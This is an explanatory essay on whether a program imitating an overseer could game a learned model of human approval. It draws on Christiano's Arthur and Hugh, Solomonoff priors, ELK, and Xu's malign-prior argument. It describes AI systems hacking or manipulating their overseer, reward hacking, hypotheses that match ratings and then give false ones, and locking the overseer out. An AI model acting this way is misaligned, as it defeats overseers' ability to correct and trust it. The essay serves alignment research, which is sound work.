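# Can a learned model of human approval be gamed by a program that imitates the overseer?

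## What is a learned model of human approval, and what could game it?

A learned model of human approval, or approval model, is a program that predicts how a person (the overseer) would rate an action. Developers build one by collecting the overseer's ratings of particular actions in particular situations (the approval data) and running a learning procedure (the learner) on them. An AI system can use the model's predictions to decide what to do. The part of the system that picks the actions is its policy. The policy is separate from the approval model, and either can go wrong while the other works as designed.

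### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an artificial agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh does not have to rate anything at that moment, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can also have hours to consider an action, with assistants and powerful computers to help, even if the real Hugh would have only seconds.

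Christiano offered this as an alternative to goal-directed AI, in which a system picks whatever action best serves some objective. In chess, Arthur plays the move Hugh would judge good, even when a goal-directed program would find a better one. The drawback is that Arthur can't play better than Hugh can recognise. But Christiano expected the design to fail gently. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, whereas a system with a wrong objective has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it. Hugh can also approve of changes to Arthur's own design. All of these advantages depend on the predictions actually being predictions of Hugh.

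How Hugh uses the rating scale also matters, because Arthur picks the action with the highest expected rating. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. For the expected ratings to reflect the stakes, Hugh has to rate driving onto a bridge that will collapse very low, and avoiding a safe bridge only slightly below the best action.

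Christiano also considered several ways Arthur could estimate Hugh's approval. In the easiest, Arthur has a question-answering system that understands ordinary language. For each action a, Arthur asks it what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think about a. In the hardest, "learning from examples", Arthur has only a procedure that takes labelled examples and predicts new values. Arthur then keeps a probabilistic model of two series: its own observations and approval_T(a), the rating of action a at time step T. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval_T(a), then records a new observation. Hugh can at any point enter a rating for any action at any time step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model. This set-up does not define approval, so Arthur has to infer what produces the ratings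 from the ones it has.

Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the others. He thought it was promising but would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. In a later note, he added that, of the versions, it most resembles training a system more or less end to end by gradient descent, the method used to train today's neural networks.

### Would Arthur manipulate Hugh?

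Christiano claimed that Arthur, even when it learns from examples, would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, doubted this. He compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000 that picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Even an AIXI that looked only one step ahead would seize the terminal that delivers its reward if it could do so in a single action. Dai saw no reason why Arthur would not do the same, or show Hugh an argument that gave him alien values and a high opinion of Arthur.

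In reply, Christiano distinguished two effects of an action: it determines which action is rated, and it may change the person who rates it. One-step AIXI accounts for both effects, while Arthur accounts only for the first. Suppose the options are doing nothing and hacking Hugh, with invented ratings. An unhacked Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.9 and hacking 0, while a hacked Hugh would rate them 0 and 1. AIXI expects 0.9 from doing nothing, which leaves Hugh unhacked, and 1 from hacking him, so it hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability q that Hugh ends up hacked, and uses the same q for both options. Doing nothing then scores 0.9 × (1 − q) and hacking scores q, so Arthur hacks only if q is above about 0.47.

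But q depends partly on what Arthur expects itself to do. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's belief that it will hack Hugh can therefore cause it to do so. He proposed keeping each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. On balance, Dai was right that "no effort" is too strong, though Arthur lacks AIXI's standing incentive to corrupt its overseer. Christiano thought the main remaining weakness was that outside actors might displace Hugh and enter ratings in his place.

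*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a proof to draw a related distinction. Its training method optimises an agent only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will turn out to be. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a human rater think that the action will end well, but it has no incentive to influence approvals at later steps.

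The same paper names approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target and lists ways engineers can supply approval in practice. The usual one is a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs and then scores new outputs while a second network, the policy, learns to score well. Developers can also have a language model do the grading. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent writes tests for software and a language model scores each test from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. In these systems the scores mostly shape the policy during training, whereas Arthur consults its prediction before every action. But like Arthur, they rely on a model that has to extend judgements to actions the overseer never rated.

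### How a learner weighs one program against another

Many different programs reproduce the same finite record of ratings but predict different ratings for a new case. Each program that predicts approval is a hypothesis, and the learner needs a rule for dividing its belief among these hypotheses. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight before seeing any data. It then multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observed ratings, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled value is the hypothesis's posterior weight, its share of the learner's belief after seeing the data.

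The common choice of prior favours simple hypotheses. Simplicity here means description length, the number of bits needed to write a program in a fixed language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with two thousand-digit numbers. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, so a program that prints it has to contain all thousand digits. The length of the shortest program that produces a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

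Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior in the 1960s. It goes by the name of the Solomonoff prior or the universal prior, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives it in this form:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p for which U(p) begins with x

Here x is the record so far as a string of bits, U is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* equivalently describes M(x) as the probability that the machine's output begins with x if fair coin flips supply its input. The learner calculates the probability that the next bit is a 1 by dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x).

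As a toy example, suppose Hugh has rated five actions, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and the record is 11010. Suppose also that only three programs reproduce this record, although in reality infinitely many do.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Posterior weight after five ratings | Prediction for the sixth | Posterior weight if Hugh enters 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 8/11 (73%) | 1 | 8/9 (89%) |
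| B | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 2/11 (18%) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 13 bits | 1/8192 | 1/11 (9%) | 1 | 1/9 (11%) |

Before the sixth rating, the learner gives approval a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Hugh then approves, which rules out B and leaves A with a probability of 89%. The ratio of A to C stays at 8 to 1 as long as both predict Hugh's ratings correctly, however many he enters. Only a rating on a case where A and C disagree can shift belief between them. Until then, the ratio depends only on the programs' lengths. If C had been 10 bits long and A 13, the learner would have given C the 89% on the same evidence.

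Hypotheses usually output probabilities rather than definite verdicts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) defines a prior over such programs, giving each a starting weight of 2^(−length), and the learner predicts with a weighted mixture of them all. Length and accuracy then trade off at a fixed rate. A program that is one bit longer than its rival must give the data twice the probability to match its weight. If the longer program correctly predicts a rating with near certainty where the rival gives even odds, it gains about one bit, so forty such ratings offset forty additional bits of code.

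*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that a set of predictions can be likely under random code either because one short program produces it or because many longer programs do. Together, eight 13-bit programs that make the same predictions carry as much weight as one 10-bit program.

The universal prior depends on the language in which programs are written, and this affects everything built on it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, some universal machine exists on which its complexity is 1. They regard this as a nuisance confined to contrived machines, because a string's complexity in any two natural languages differs by no more than the length of a short interpreter that translates one into the other. That bound is good enough for most theorems. But when two particular hypotheses are compared, the choice of language can decide which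 is favored whenever their lengths differ by less than the interpreter's length.

The other is a guarantee, proved by Solomonoff, that the learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities if a computable process generates the data. The proof in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the total expected error over an unlimited sequence is finite. A bad hypothesis can still do lasting harm, because the bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur, and one badly wrong rating on a decision of great consequence can fit within it. No computer can calculate the universal prior M exactly, although programs can approximate it from below. M therefore describes an idealised learner, and applying results about it to real learners requires further argument.

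### Three kinds of program that fit the same ratings

A faithful model is a hypothesis that predicts Hugh's approvals by computing something that tracks how he judges, in both old and new cases. It may be crude or uncertain, but when circumstances change, its predictions change for roughly the same reasons that Hugh's ratings would.

A shortcut is a hypothesis that fits the approval data by relying on a feature that happened to correlate with approval. Christiano expected even a fairly weak reasoner to notice that actions which get Hugh candy tend to win his approval. A hypothesis that contained only this regularity would be a shortcut, and it would rate stealing candy highly. For present-day systems, the feature might be an answer's length or how flattering it is. A shortcut has no aim, so it goes wrong wherever the feature doesn't match Hugh's judgement, regardless of who gains or loses.

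A mimic reproduces the approval data because doing so serves an aim of its own. It has an aim in the sense that it contains a procedure that selects outputs by their likely effects. While the learner is still comparing hypotheses, the output that best serves the aim is usually the rating Hugh would really give, because a wrong prediction lowers the program's posterior weight. Later, a different rating may steer the learner towards the result the procedure selects for, and the program then outputs that rating instead of Hugh's. Researchers call such a program a malign hypothesis.

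Suppose that Arthur maintains a company's computers and that Hugh has approved thousands of routine backups. All three kinds of program predict that he will approve the next one. Arthur then considers a backup that would copy the company's data to an unknown outside address. The faithful model predicts a low rating. A shortcut that relies on the word "backup" predicts a high one, whatever the address. A mimic predicts a high rating if this particular copy serves its aim, and otherwise predicts the rating Hugh would give. In the toy case above, B could be a shortcut that the sixth rating exposed, and A and C could be a faithful model and a mimic, but a learner that uses only program lengths and past predictions cannot determine which is which.

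### Two senses of gaming

Gaming a model of approval usually means that a policy finds actions that a fixed approval model overrates. This is commonly called reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. OpenAI had rewarded its models for a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that it later audited, the reward signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not. The models took up the habit, and it spread to conversations in which nobody had asked for that style. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. Training had pushed the policy towards a flaw in the signal, though nothing in the signal was aiming at goblins.

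Gaming in the other sense, the subject here, happens inside the learner. The learner comes to trust a hypothesis that predicts Hugh's ratings correctly, and the hypothesis then uses that trust to give a false rating where it will have an effect. Arthur's policy can work exactly as designed, taking the action with the highest predicted rating, and still choose badly because the prediction is wrong.

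The posterior weight a mimic needs to change what Arthur does depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the mimic rates its favoured action 1 and the alternative 0, and a faithful model holds the rest of the weight. If the faithful model rates those actions 0 and 1, the mimic needs more than half of the weight. If the faithful model rates them 0.79 and 0.80, the mimic needs only about 1%. If Hugh enters the true rating afterwards, the mimic loses weight just as B did, but too late to prevent Arthur's action.

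*Approval directed agents* includes this possibility among the ways learning from examples might go wrong. Somebody other than Hugh might enter the ratings. Arthur might come to believe it is in a simulation whose operator wants to manipulate it. And the simplest explanation for Hugh's judgements might be "a simple program motivated to 'mimic'" the two series in order to influence Arthur. Christiano thought most of these exceptions were quite obscure, though worth keeping in mind. The worry depends on the premise that such a program would be simpler than a faithful account of Hugh, which he did not argue for in the essay.

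## How does a mimic differ from a faithful model of the person?

Suppose for now that the premise is true and a mimic is the shortest program that reproduces Hugh's ratings. It gives the same output as a faithful model on the recorded cases, but the two programs arrive at that output differently.

A mimic and a faithful model both have to predict how Hugh would respond to the facts of a case, such as where a backup would send the company's data. The faithful model outputs that prediction as its rating, while the mimic first compares the likely effects of doing so with those of giving other ratings.

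Because of this comparison, the mimic's ratings can depend on facts that have no bearing on Hugh's judgement. For example, Hugh might rate one of two identical backups tomorrow and never look at the other. If he would judge them alike, a faithful model gives them the same rating, but a mimic may not, because it loses less by giving a false rating when Hugh won't give a true one.

But one wrong prediction isn't enough to identify a mimic, because a faithful model can also misjudge a case unlike any that Hugh has rated. The two mistakes may look the same from outside.

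### A ten-bit head start

Let the faithful model take 1,000 bits to write down and the mimic 990. These lengths are invented, and a usable model of a person would be far longer, but only the difference between them affects the odds. A ten-bit difference gives the mimic 2^10, or 1,024, times the faithful model's prior weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learner considers no other programs. After any set of ratings, Bayes' rule gives:

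odds of mimic to faithful model = 1,024 × (probability the mimic gave those ratings) ÷ (probability the faithful model gave them)

Hugh now rates ten thousand routine actions. Both programs assign the same probability to each rating, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1, as they would even after ten million such ratings.

Arthur then considers a harmful action that would serve the mimic's aim. The mimic predicts approval with a probability of 0.99, and the faithful model with a probability of 0.01. The learner's weighted average is (1,024 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 1,025, or about 0.99. If no alternative scores higher, Arthur takes the action. Hugh disapproves of it. The mimic had given disapproval a probability of 0.01 and the faithful model 0.99, so the odds favoring the mimic over the faithful model fall by a factor of 99.

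| Ratings so far | Odds of mimic to faithful model | Learner's prediction of approval for a harmful action of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 agreed cases | 1,024 to 1 | 0.99 |
| One disapproval | about 10 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Two disapprovals | about 0.1 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Three disapprovals | about 0.001 to 1 | 0.01 |

After one disapproval, the learner still gives approval a probability of 0.90, so Arthur may well repeat the action. The faithful model moves ahead only after the second disapproval.

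Ratings count against a mimic only when it differs from Hugh's judgement, and here Hugh rates an action only after Arthur has taken it. If the harmful action also locks Hugh out of the terminal, he never enters even the first disapproval, and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1. To avoid this, some proposals have the learner ask the overseer for a rating before acting whenever its leading hypotheses disagree.

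The number of disapprovals needed to overcome the mimic's lead grows in proportion to the gap in length between the two programs. Each disapproval offsets log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, so a mimic with a 100-bit advantage would still lead after fifteen. If the faithful model were instead shorter by ten bits, the learner would predict approval with a probability of only about 0.01, and Arthur would not take the harmful action.

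A mimic can also differ less from the faithful model. Suppose Hugh approves of a certain kind of action four times in ten. The faithful model predicts 0.4 and the mimic predicts 0.6. Each disapproval now cuts the mimic's odds by only a third, and each approval raises them by half. On average the mimic loses about 0.12 bits per rating, so its ten-bit lead lasts about 85 ratings. In a close decision, a difference of 0.2 is enough to change what Arthur does.

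### Why a small total error can include a disaster

The learner in this example is badly wrong about the harmful action, yet it satisfies Solomonoff's convergence guarantee. For a computable process µ that generates yes-or-no outcomes, the 1978 theorem behind that guarantee limits the total error of the universal prior M:

expected value of Σ (Mₜ − µₜ)² ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(µ)

Here Mₜ is the probability the learner assigns to approval in case t, µₜ is the true probability, and K(µ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes µ. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the bound for two-outcome series, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347. The version in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber,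 2007) is twice as large because it adds up the error on both outcomes instead of one.

The proof rests on a property of every Bayesian mixture, which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) sets out. The mixture gives the true hypothesis some prior weight w, so it gives any record at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The log-probability the mixture gives the record is therefore at most ln(1/w) lower than the one the true hypothesis gives, however long the record grows. The expected squared errors add up to at most half of ln(1/w).

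In the two-program example, suppose the faithful model is correct. Its prior weight is 1/1,025, so the limit is half of ln 1,025, or about 3.5. The learner's squared error is zero in each of the ten thousand routine cases, then 0.96, 0.80 and 0.01 for three harmful actions in a row. The total of about 1.8 is well within the limit and averages less than 0.0002 per case, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would think this an excellent approval model.

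The routine ratings don't reduce future error, either. The same reasoning applies from any point in the record, with the faithful model's current weight in place of its prior weight. After ten thousand cases on which the models agree, that weight is still 1/1,025, so the limit on future error is still 3.5.

Chernov and colleagues bound the learner's future error by the amount of information about the true process that the record lacks, plus a term for the record's length. In one example, every item in the series is the same colour image, 512 pixels by 512. A random image of that size takes over six million bits to describe, and Solomonoff's bound allows errors on that scale. Once the learner has seen the first image, the new bound falls to a small constant, because that image contains all the information about the rest. Ten thousand routine approvals, however, give the learner no information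 about which of its two programs is right about the harmful action.

Chernov and colleagues also note that the universal prior is too general to support any useful statement about its accuracy at a particular time. Narrower assumptions do allow such statements. For example, if Hugh's approvals were like tosses of a single biased coin, ten thousand of them would be enough to estimate his approval rate to within about 0.01, and the estimate would apply equally to the next toss. But this guarantee assumes that all cases are alike, so it doesn't cover the unusual case in which a mimic does its damage.

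Hutter extends the result from predictions to decisions, showing that a learner that acts on the mixture suffers only a little more loss than one that knows the truth. The theorem requires every loss to lie between 0 and 1. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a learner that knew the truth would suffer no loss, then a prior weight of 1/1,025 on the truth limits the mixture learner's expected loss to the equivalent of just under fourteen disasters.

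Arthur's situation is also less favourable than the one the theorem describes. The theorem assumes that the learner's decisions don't affect the series of outcomes, but one of Arthur's actions can determine whether Hugh enters another rating. The sum of errors also covers only the cases Hugh rates, so a false prediction about an action he never rates adds nothing to it.

### Which judgement should the model predict?

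"The rating Hugh would give" can mean the rating he would type there and then, or the one he would reach after long reflection. A designer might also want the model to track the quality that Hugh is trying to judge, such as whether the company's data is safe. Christiano chose the reflective rating for Arthur. Most of the ratings that anyone can afford to collect, however, are the quick kind. The backups show how these targets come apart:

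| Proposed backup | Rating Hugh would type | Rating after long reflection | Is the data safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company's archive | High | High | Yes |
| To an unknown outside address | Low | Low | No |
| To an outside address disguised as the archive | High | Low | No |
| As above, with a disguise that no human investigation would uncover | High | High | No |

If Hugh types most of his ratings quickly, a mimic matches the first column of ratings by default, but gives a different rating whenever that would better serve its aim.

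Hugh's slips affect which program the learner favours. Suppose he would reverse twenty of his ten thousand typed ratings on reflection. One program predicts what he types and another predicts his reflective judgement, both with 99% confidence. The second program loses 6.6 bits to the first on each of the twenty ratings, or about 133 bits in total. The scoring that removes a mimic therefore also removes a program with better judgement than Hugh's. Marking some ratings as considered and others as quick would let one program learn to predict both, though the considered ones take up Hugh's time.

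Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse a related problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast video, and the system searches for actions whose videos they will like. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The predictor can forecast the misleading video only if its internal variables reflect the tampering. Developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read those variables and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

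Two different reporters answer all of those questions correctly. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and reports which of these is true. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and reports that. When the system later finds a way of tampering that people can't recognise, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

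Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator and the direct translator have the same error on the training cases, so it isn't obvious which one training would find. They describe the human simulator as "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since people produced the labels, and any mistake in those labels favours it. Simplicity may favour it too. In *ELK prize results*, which assesses proposed solutions, the Alignment Research Center considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

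A faithful simulation of the person is a failure in the SmartVault case, but it may be the goal for Arthur. If a disguised backup would fool Hugh, the correct prediction is that he would type a high rating. The human simulator is not a mimic, because it has no aim. It would keep predicting Hugh's response in new cases, even when a false rating would be useful to somebody. Training methods that work against the human simulator could therefore remove the faithful model from an approval-directed agent and leave a mimic in place.

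So a faithful model should predict how Hugh would judge under stated conditions, whether he has ten seconds or ten hours. This standard separates it from a mimic without requiring Hugh to be right. A faithful model doesn't make Arthur safe, because Arthur will still take a harmful action that Hugh would mistakenly approve. Giving the imagined Hugh more time and better assistants reduces the number of such actions but probably doesn't eliminate them.

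### Does simplicity separate Hugh's values from his errors?

To infer what Hugh really wants from his ratings, a learner has to know which ratings are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), show that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An explanation is a pair (p, R) that yields the person's actual behaviour. They assume the observer already knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so more data can't help.

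Suppose that Hugh rejects unlabelled backups in the morning and approves them late on Fridays. At least five explanations fit:

| What Hugh wants | How he turns it into ratings |
|---|---|
| Careful backups | Sensibly, except that he gets careless when tired |
| To give exactly the ratings he gives | By always choosing the rating he wants most |
| To avoid exactly the ratings he gives | By always choosing the rating he wants least |
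| Nothing at all | By giving those ratings whatever he wants |
| Careless backups | By acting as a tired but sensible person would who wanted the opposite |

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Hugh's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The second, third and fourth explanations are each such a description plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. The fifth is the first with two minus signs added, one on the wants and one on the planner, so it is about as long as the first. A learner that chooses explanations by length therefore can't determine whether Hugh wants careful backups or careless ones.

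Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain detailed information about human bias. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, although cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds about it. The results assume a reasonable programming language.

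An agent that acts on the inferred wants could do very badly, because for any course of action, some candidate reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. Yet people can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people want and what counts as roughly rational. A learner would need some of these too, because observation alone can't supply them.

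The five explanations all predict the same rating for every situation, so a learner that only has to predict what Hugh will type never needs to choose between them. This is an advantage of predicting approval instead of inferring values. A mimic is not one of these explanations, and it poses a different problem. Complete knowledge of Hugh's behaviour would expose a mimic wherever it departed from him, but would not rule out any of the five explanations.

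Reflective approval keeps some of this advantage. If the observer knows how Hugh would rate an action after ten hours with assistants, that rating is part of his behaviour. But somebody has to decide which conditions count as proper reflection. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, so two reasonable briefings could lead Hugh to different considered ratings. Choosing between the briefings requires a normative assumption, though a smaller one than a complete theory of Hugh's errors.

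### When the substitute parts from the real overseer

Arthur can't ask Hugh about every action it considers, so a learned model judges them in his place. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski identified this as one of the most prominent problems with approval-directed agents: "how do we trust the learned model of human evaluation itself"? The answer depends on what happens when the model and Hugh disagree.

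Arthur is safer if his model of Hugh sometimes disagrees with the real Hugh. Suppose somebody drugs Hugh and he begins to approve of everything. A safer model would still predict the ratings he would have given undrugged. Demski describes a similar benefit in agents that assess a plan by their present standard of value, instead of predicting what that standard will be after they carry out the plan. Such an agent gains nothing by tampering with the standard. But a learner that judges programs only by length and accuracy won't discount the drugged ratings. Each one shifts weight towards whichever program predicted it, by the same 6.6 bits as an ordinary rating if the programs gave it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. To prevent this, somebody has to tell the learner which ratings count.

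Demski also found a hypothesis that no label can refute. Suppose people teach a system what bridge-building is by labelling examples. The system could hypothesize that "building a bridge" means the particular situations people labelled that way for this particular system. This hypothesis will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. If the trainers add examples of ways the system could fool itself, labelled as failures, the hypothesis will fit those too, because it covers whatever labels people give the system.

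For Arthur, the equivalent hypothesis is that approval means whatever the terminal records. If Hugh's sleeve catches a key and enters a 1, this hypothesis predicts the entry correctly and the faithful model doesn't. The hypothesis is a shortcut rather than a mimic because it has no aim. It can still lead Arthur to the same kind of action, because it predicts a high rating for anything that ends with someone else at the terminal entering 1s. Two disapprovals were enough to overturn the mimic's lead, but no entry at the terminal can count against this hypothesis.

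Demski suggested a different kind of feedback, in which people judge made-up examples, including ones set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. For example, Hugh might be asked about a backup at an imaginary company that has no terminal and no Arthur. This helps only if the learner treats his answer as a fact about that company. If it treats the answer as another terminal entry, the unwanted hypothesis fits again. Demski also expected difficulty because people can't judge a system's hypotheses unless the system can explain its learned models in terms they understand.

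Once a substitute has gone wrong, Arthur also relies on it to assess possible corrections. Arthur could show Hugh the proposed backup and wait for his answer. But if waiting would interfere with the mimic's aim, the mimic can predict that Hugh would disapprove of the delay, and at odds of 1,024 to 1 the learner will predict the same. Christiano's design lets Hugh rate any action at any time, regardless of what Arthur chooses, but Hugh would have to notice the backup before he could intervene.

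## Why might the shortest program that fits the approvals be a mimic?

So far, the mimic's ten-bit lead has been an assumption. The argument for it began as a warning about defining people mathematically. Suppose a designer wants to define "Hugh" without working out how his mind operates, so they record a great deal of his behaviour and define him as the shortest program that reproduces the record. Christiano (2011) argued in *Hazards for formal specifications* that this program might not describe Hugh in particular. If the universe follows short, deterministic laws, the program may simulate the universe and read off what Hugh does. And if a more powerful agent is simulating Hugh's world, that agent may be able to control the results of the designer's experiment without anyone in the simulation noticing.

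Christiano's *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) extended the warning. In his example, an AI predicts the signal from a camera, and people base economically significant decisions on the predictions. A natural description of that signal is long because it has to explain how the camera works and pick out one sensor from everything else in the universe, so a shorter description could exist. Christiano concluded that programs containing agents with their own aims probably hold the largest share of the weight whenever someone uses the universal prior for a decision that matters. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the fullest account of the reasoning and adds examples and rough numbers.

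### Four programs that predict what Hugh types

Xu imagines a learner that uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. Hugh, entering ratings at his terminal, is such a person. Each of these programs could predict him:

| What the program simulates | What keeps it short | What makes it long |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh and his immediate surroundings | Hugh is easy to find | It has to contain the detailed state of a brain and a room |
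| The whole Earth | It needs no special boundary around Hugh | It has to contain the state of a planet and find Hugh on it |
| Our universe from its beginning | The laws and the starting state may be brief | It has to find one terminal in an enormous universe |
| Another universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | Its laws may be briefer still, and the inhabitants do the searching | It needs a rule for reading the output, and inhabitants who choose to copy this record |

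Simulating a universe could be simpler than simulating a room under the universal prior, which depends on how long a program is, regardless of how long it runs. A loop that runs 10^100 times can be shorter than one that runs 48,271,936,605 times, because the larger number takes fewer symbols to write. Similarly, the start of the universe may be far shorter to describe than the state of Hugh's room at a particular moment.

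Finding Hugh uses up much of this saving. A few lines of code can count through every thousand-digit number, but the program needs all thousand digits of a particular random number to stop there. Xu thinks "simulate our universe and pick out the typing" may well be the shortest of the first three programs, but expects picking out the typing to be very complicated.

Bridge rules are the instructions that connect a simulated world to the learner's data. In a review below Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the mimics' advantage to needing less code for these rules. In the fourth program, the inhabitants work out for themselves that Hugh's terminal is worth copying, so the code doesn't have to specify its location.

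### How a detour can save length

Xu illustrates this kind of saving with an invented programming language, python^10. It works like Python, except that the programmer must type each letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python, so the programmer can instead type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put the normal print instruction in quotation marks, which takes 66 characters.

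Using exec saves only one character here, but it saves more as the program gets longer. Code with 1,000 letters would need 10,000 in python^10 but only about 1,040 with exec. Even without exec, the shortest way to write a long enough program would be to define an interpreter for a more concise language and write the rest in that language, because the interpreter has to be included only once.

Suppose python^10 has a security feature that Python lacks. The shortest version of almost every program would lose it, because that version would run as ordinary Python. In the analogy, python^10 stands for the language in which the learner measures length, and Python stands for another universe. If the shortest description of Hugh's ratings goes through that universe, its inhabitants can influence the ratings.

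### How a simulated world becomes a mimic

Very short laws can produce complicated results. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Some starting patterns grow without limit, and in a close variant called HighLife, one pattern of 12 cells copies itself. Xu expects that agents with preferences would evolve in some simple worlds, because evolution is a simple regularity. Those agents would probably control more and more of their world, since resources help with almost any aim.

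The program also needs a rule for turning the simulated world into predictions, such as "read this cell once every million steps". The laws, the starting pattern and the reading rule together make up one hypothesis, and nothing in its code mentions Hugh. If the hypothesis is a mimic, the aim behind its predictions is that of whoever controls the cell.

The inhabitants can't observe the learner directly, but they can study physics. If they discover that their physical laws have a short description, they can infer that anyone who uses a universal prior gives some weight to a program that simulates them, so their actions at certain places affect somebody's predictions. Humans are in the same position. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We would control that program's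 predictions by moving iron.

This program has almost no weight because its reading rule is so elaborate. The inhabitants would look for the simplest rules they can control. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than most others, and reading it directly is simpler than reversing its value. They could use several such places at once. Because weight halves with every extra bit, controlling a few small regions might give them most of the available influence without disrupting the rest of their world.

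The inhabitants would want this influence because some predictions guide decisions. Xu's example is a learner that helps people decide which program to write and run next. If the inhabitants controlled its predictions, they could get people to run a program that served their values, or even one that recreated them in our universe. Not every civilisation would be interested, but Christiano pointed out in his 2016 essay that if one in a thousand tried, singling those out would take only about ten bits.

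The inhabitants must first match Hugh's ratings to have any influence over Arthur. They simulate worlds like ours, find Hugh at his terminal, and set their cell to the rating he gives. After they have given ten thousand correct ratings on routine backups, Arthur considers writing and running a powerful new program that they favour. Hugh would reject it, but the inhabitants set the cell to 1.

Xu compares the argument to a claim that something exists, because it needs only one universe whose inhabitants want to influence this decision and whose program is short compared with others that predict Hugh equally well. Most simple universes may contain no agents, or agents with no interest in us. Inhabitants who gained control of one universe might also use it to influence learners elsewhere, though Xu was unsure whether this would have a strong effect or none.

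### Why the plan to deceive adds no length

Suppose a programmer takes a faithful model of Hugh and adds a line that makes it give a false rating when Arthur considers the new program. The resulting mimic is longer than the original by that line, so the universal prior gives it less weight. This makes it natural to think that any mimic must be longer than a faithful model.

Xu replies that the program's inhabitants work out the deception themselves. The program contains only laws, a starting pattern and a reading rule. Similarly, a chess program's code gives the rules and a method for comparing positions, and in some game the program may sacrifice its queen on move 30. No line of the code describes that sacrifice, so ruling it out wouldn't make the program shorter and, if anything, would require an extra line.

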